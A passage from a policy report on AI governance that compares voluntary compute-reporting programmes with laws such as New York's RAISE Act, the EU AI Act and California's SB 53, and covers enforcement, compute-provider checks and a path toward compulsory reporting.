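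A legal duty would also bind the fifth developer, but laws leave out some developers and models too. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It would not cover the invented model from earlier sections. The text from the New York State Legislature also applies most duties and the main fines only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained an equally large model would have to report serious incidents, but the act's main penalty clause would not apply to it.

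### Leaving when a promise becomes expensive

A developer deciding whether to leave a voluntary programme compares the cost of staying with the cost of leaving. Suppose leaving would cost it $25 million in reputation and lost business. Membership normally costs $2 million a year, so it stays. Then a safety test goes badly, and the programme's rules require the developer to hold back a model that would earn $100 million a month. After about eight days, the delay has cost more than leaving would.

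When the situation a promise was made for arises, a company has more to lose than before by staying in a voluntary programme, but hardly more to lose by leaving. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause fits this pattern. Even in a programme that involved only reporting, a member might leave just before a training run it wanted to hide.

A company cannot opt out of a law, but it can break the law and pay the fine. The New York State Legislature's *Violations* (2026), the RAISE Act's section on penalties, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the developer in the example, $1 million is about what seven hours of delay would cost. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion, which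 it could not treat as an ordinary business expense.

Enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what happened after the United States required banks to report large cash transactions. Regulators did not enforce the duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied properly, so the compulsory scheme worked much like a weak voluntary one. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, reporting rose sharply across the industry. That was a small sum for a large bank, so the other banks were probably responding to the sign that regulators had begun to enforce the law.

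### The American reporting duty that came and went

The United States briefly had compulsory compute reporting. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies training very large models or owning very large computing clusters. The department used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information by subpoena, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The operator of a voluntary programme can do none of this without a member's consent.

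Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, only 88 days after the order. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, major AI developers and compute providers responded. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent version, which the Federal Register (2024) sets out in full. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the department if it had carried out, or planned within six months, either of two things:

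- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- the purchase or construction of a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections between its machines.

The cluster threshold equals 100,000 of the chips used in this report's examples, so the hypothetical 16,000-chip cluster would have fallen far below it. After a notification, the department would send questions about the company's training plans, security and safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

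Officials expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. If it covered 15, each would spend about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. A voluntary programme with similar questions would probably take about as long, which is little for companies of this size.

The proposal relied on companies' own answers. A legal duty can make a company answer, but officials still need a way to check whether the answer is true. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, Chaudhry (2024) argued in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that the department should also create a register of large groups of chips and develop ways to verify it directly. Chaudhry also wanted a confidential channel for employees, who might know that their company's report was misleading.

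President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The proposed rule never took effect, and its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not finalised (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The Defense Production Act remains, so a later president could order a new survey quickly.

### What the laws require in December 2026

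Most of the newer laws use compute to define which companies they cover, but require those companies to provide information about other things. The table shows the status of the main measures.

| Measure | Compute threshold | What it requires on compute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order and proposed rule | 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Notice of large runs and clusters | Order revoked in January 2025; rule never finalised |
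| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, and a record of training compute | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No compute figure | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | No compute figure | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Chip Security Act | None | The location of exported chips, not their use | Bill before Congress |

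The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is capable enough to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

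California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, and to tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. It also strengthens protection for employees who report violations (California Legislature, 2025). A voluntary programme that invited employees to come forward could not make it illegal for their employer to dismiss them for doing so.

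New York's law is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. Under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must include the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact staff, but not its chips or training runs. The state opened its registration website on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A comparable law in Illinois starts in 2027.

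State officials can also investigate. On 29 September 2026, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents in an inquiry into incidents involving its models, including the attack on Hugging Face (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The operator of a voluntary programme could only have asked OpenAI for them.

The draft Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling, would require a way to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could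 meet it. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

In November the bill was one of three on chip security that senators might add to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed that three chip-export bills could be added. These probably include the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December. If Congress passes it, location checks like those in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could become a legal requirement.

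### Checks by compute providers

A developer that refuses to join a programme still needs chips. Egan and Heim therefore want the US government to require compute providers to check their largest customers, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The provider would confirm who the customer is, who really owns it and broadly what it wants the compute for. It would keep records, report customers that fit a high-risk description set by the government, and stop serving a customer if the rules required it.

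The provider would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a customer rents 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the provider assumes that every chip runs at top speed, the warnings come after about 36 and 58 days, and the total reaches the threshold after 72. The invented training run ended after 65 days, so it would have triggered both warnings but no full check. Its true compute was only 36% of the threshold, so the provider's method would have overestimated it.

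Egan and Heim suggest that such checks could also show whether developers were keeping their voluntary commitments. If the government made the commitments compulsory, providers could ask any company for evidence of compliance before renting it a large cluster, whether or not it had joined the programme.

The proposal concentrates on rented compute, and Egan and Heim leave open whether companies that use their own chips should keep similar records. If they need not, the proposal would miss Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Customers could still split their work between providers, and antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other. Strict American rules could also send some customers to providers abroad. The United States does not appear to have any such duty in force for large AI customers in general.

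### The case for voluntary programmes

Laws do not always last longer than voluntary commitments. The White House commitments of 2023 outlasted the executive order that followed them. In May 2025 the Commerce Department scrapped another Biden measure, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Kharon, it did so 48 hours before companies had to comply. The Trump administration withdrew a planned chip export rule of its own in March 2026. A former official told Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration.

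All of these were executive branch decisions, which a president or department can reverse alone. A statute is harder to remove, but legislators can still change it. New York, for example, repealed and replaced the first version of its RAISE Act before it took effect. A voluntary programme with committed members could survive a change of government better than an executive order, though probably not better than a statute.

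Fixed thresholds are another weakness. New York's statute sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the office that administers the law will not publish its first annual report, which may recommend changes, until 2028. Even at the slowest rate of progress cited earlier, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations to train when the law took effect would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ by then. The operator of a voluntary programme could change its threshold in a few weeks if its members agreed. Legislators can gain some of this flexibility by letting an agency set the figure, as the EU's AI Act does.

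Agencies may also lack expertise. New York's AI oversight office, known as DIGIT, announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), less than four months before its law took effect. The state has since made plans for a new research centre at Binghamton University to help review companies' frameworks, and the attorney general created an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Developers will pay the oversight office's costs. A voluntary programme could train officials before they had to enforce anything, but it would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts and could not charge companies that stayed out.

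A pilot can show which questions work before companies face penalties for wrong answers. In the United States, for example, the Commerce Department raised the connection speed that defined a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second between the executive order and the proposed rule, and it asked the public whether quarterly reports were too frequent. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) calls the department's survey a pilot, but that survey was compulsory. A government with legal powers can test a form on every relevant company, including those that would never volunteer. The argument for a voluntary pilot is therefore strongest where officials have no such powers or are unwilling to use them.

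### Do voluntary programmes delay laws?

Critics fear that governments will treat a voluntary programme as a reason not to legislate. The federal record gives this fear some support. American companies have been making voluntary promises since July 2023, and Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026. But Congress is divided on AI for many other reasons, so it might not have passed one even without the promises.

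The states of California, New York and Illinois all legislated after companies had made voluntary promises. New York's legislators noted that major developers had made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some still gave inconsistent or insufficient information. They concluded that disclosure had to be compulsory. They could use the voluntary frameworks as a guide to what the law should require.

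Companies' lobbying supports the critics better than their promises do. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year and announced their support a month after the governor signed it. A company can support voluntary reporting while opposing a law that would require it. Legislators could reduce the risk that a pilot delays legislation by giving it an end date and deciding in advance what evidence would lead to a law.

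Voluntary commitments can also multiply. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the AI company Silo AI, said that they helped to bridge the gap between practice and legislation but added to the complexity developers faced. *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* (Hersey, 2025), which reports his remarks, also quotes the policy researcher Lisa Soder, who wanted legislation because companies' frameworks were full of phrases such as "we may decide".

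### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes general legal duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, and a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign, describes specific ways to meet them. The European AI Office oversaw the code's drafting, and its head said more than a thousand organisations were taking part.

A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, officials will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code and may take this into account when setting a fine. A company that does not sign must explain how else it meets its duties, and can expect more requests for information. Signing therefore brings lighter treatment by the regulator, which is the best-documented benefit of voluntary programmes in other industries.

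When the code opened for signature in the summer of 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both remained subject to the Act, as would any signatory that left the code, so the problem of the fifth developer largely disappears.

The code also includes a standard form on which developers record a model's training compute and how they measured it. The AI Office can ask to see the completed form. A voluntary programme elsewhere could adopt the same form.

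### Contracts and public claims

Governments and companies can also make reporting a condition of something a developer wants. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited chip exports to most countries, but providers could have obtained higher limits by meeting security standards and agreeing to strict reporting, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. A public contract could similarly require a developer to file training run reports. If the developer stopped filing them, the government could end the contract or sue for damages. If the developer lied to get paid, US law would let the government recover three times its losses. But the duty would end with the contract, and would not apply to a developer that did not want the government's business.

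Laws against deception apply to companies' public promises, even voluntary ones. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and securities law forbids false statements that would matter to investors. If a developer advertised that it reported every large training run but hid one, it would mislead customers and investors who relied on the claim, and regulators could bring a case. States have their own deception laws, and New York has been widening its law so that the attorney general can act against more kinds of exploitative practice, as National Law Review explains.

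These laws punish false statements, so a company can avoid liability by promising nothing or by using the kind of vague language Soder described. For a first offence, the Federal Trade Commission often obtains an order to stop and can seek heavy penalties only if the company breaks that order. A false report that a private operator keeps confidential might not mislead any customer directly. If a federal agency ran the programme, a deliberately false report could be a crime even though the company had volunteered it. This is a good reason to prefer a government operator, although it may make companies' lawyers more reluctant to let them join.

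New York's RAISE Act goes further. It forbids large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also lets the attorney general seek a fine if a developer fails to follow its framework. A developer may still change its framework, including by withdrawing a promise as Anthropic did, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

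### From voluntary to compulsory

Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and in January 2026 California became the first state to require them from large developers. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules.

Compute reporting could follow a similar path:

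1. A few developers and compute providers test a common report for a year or two and agree on how to count compute.
2. Governments and large customers require the report in their contracts, which makes staying out more expensive.
3. Members add the duty to report to their published safety frameworks. In New York, the attorney general could then probably enforce it.
4. A regulator accepts the programme's report as evidence that a company is meeting a broader legal duty, as the EU does with its code.
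5. A legislature requires the report from every developer above a threshold, and compute providers check for companies that have not filed one.

The third step could backfire, because a developer that risks a fine for breaking a promise has a reason to leave that promise out of its framework. The operator would therefore need to make the promise a condition of membership.

New York's law contains a model for the fourth step. The state may accept federal incident-reporting standards, including guidance documents, if they are at least about as strict as its own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. After that, failing to meet the standard violates New York law, even if the federal document was only guidance. Legislators could write a similar clause for compute reports.

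The last step would require little new drafting. State laws already identify developers by their training compute, so those developers must have some estimate of it. California or New York could ask them to state the figure in the reports they already publish, or to send it confidentially to the state, and could take further questions from the rejected federal rule. The legislature would also have to pay for people who can check the answers. This would be much easier if a voluntary programme had already trained auditors and compared developers' figures with providers' bills.
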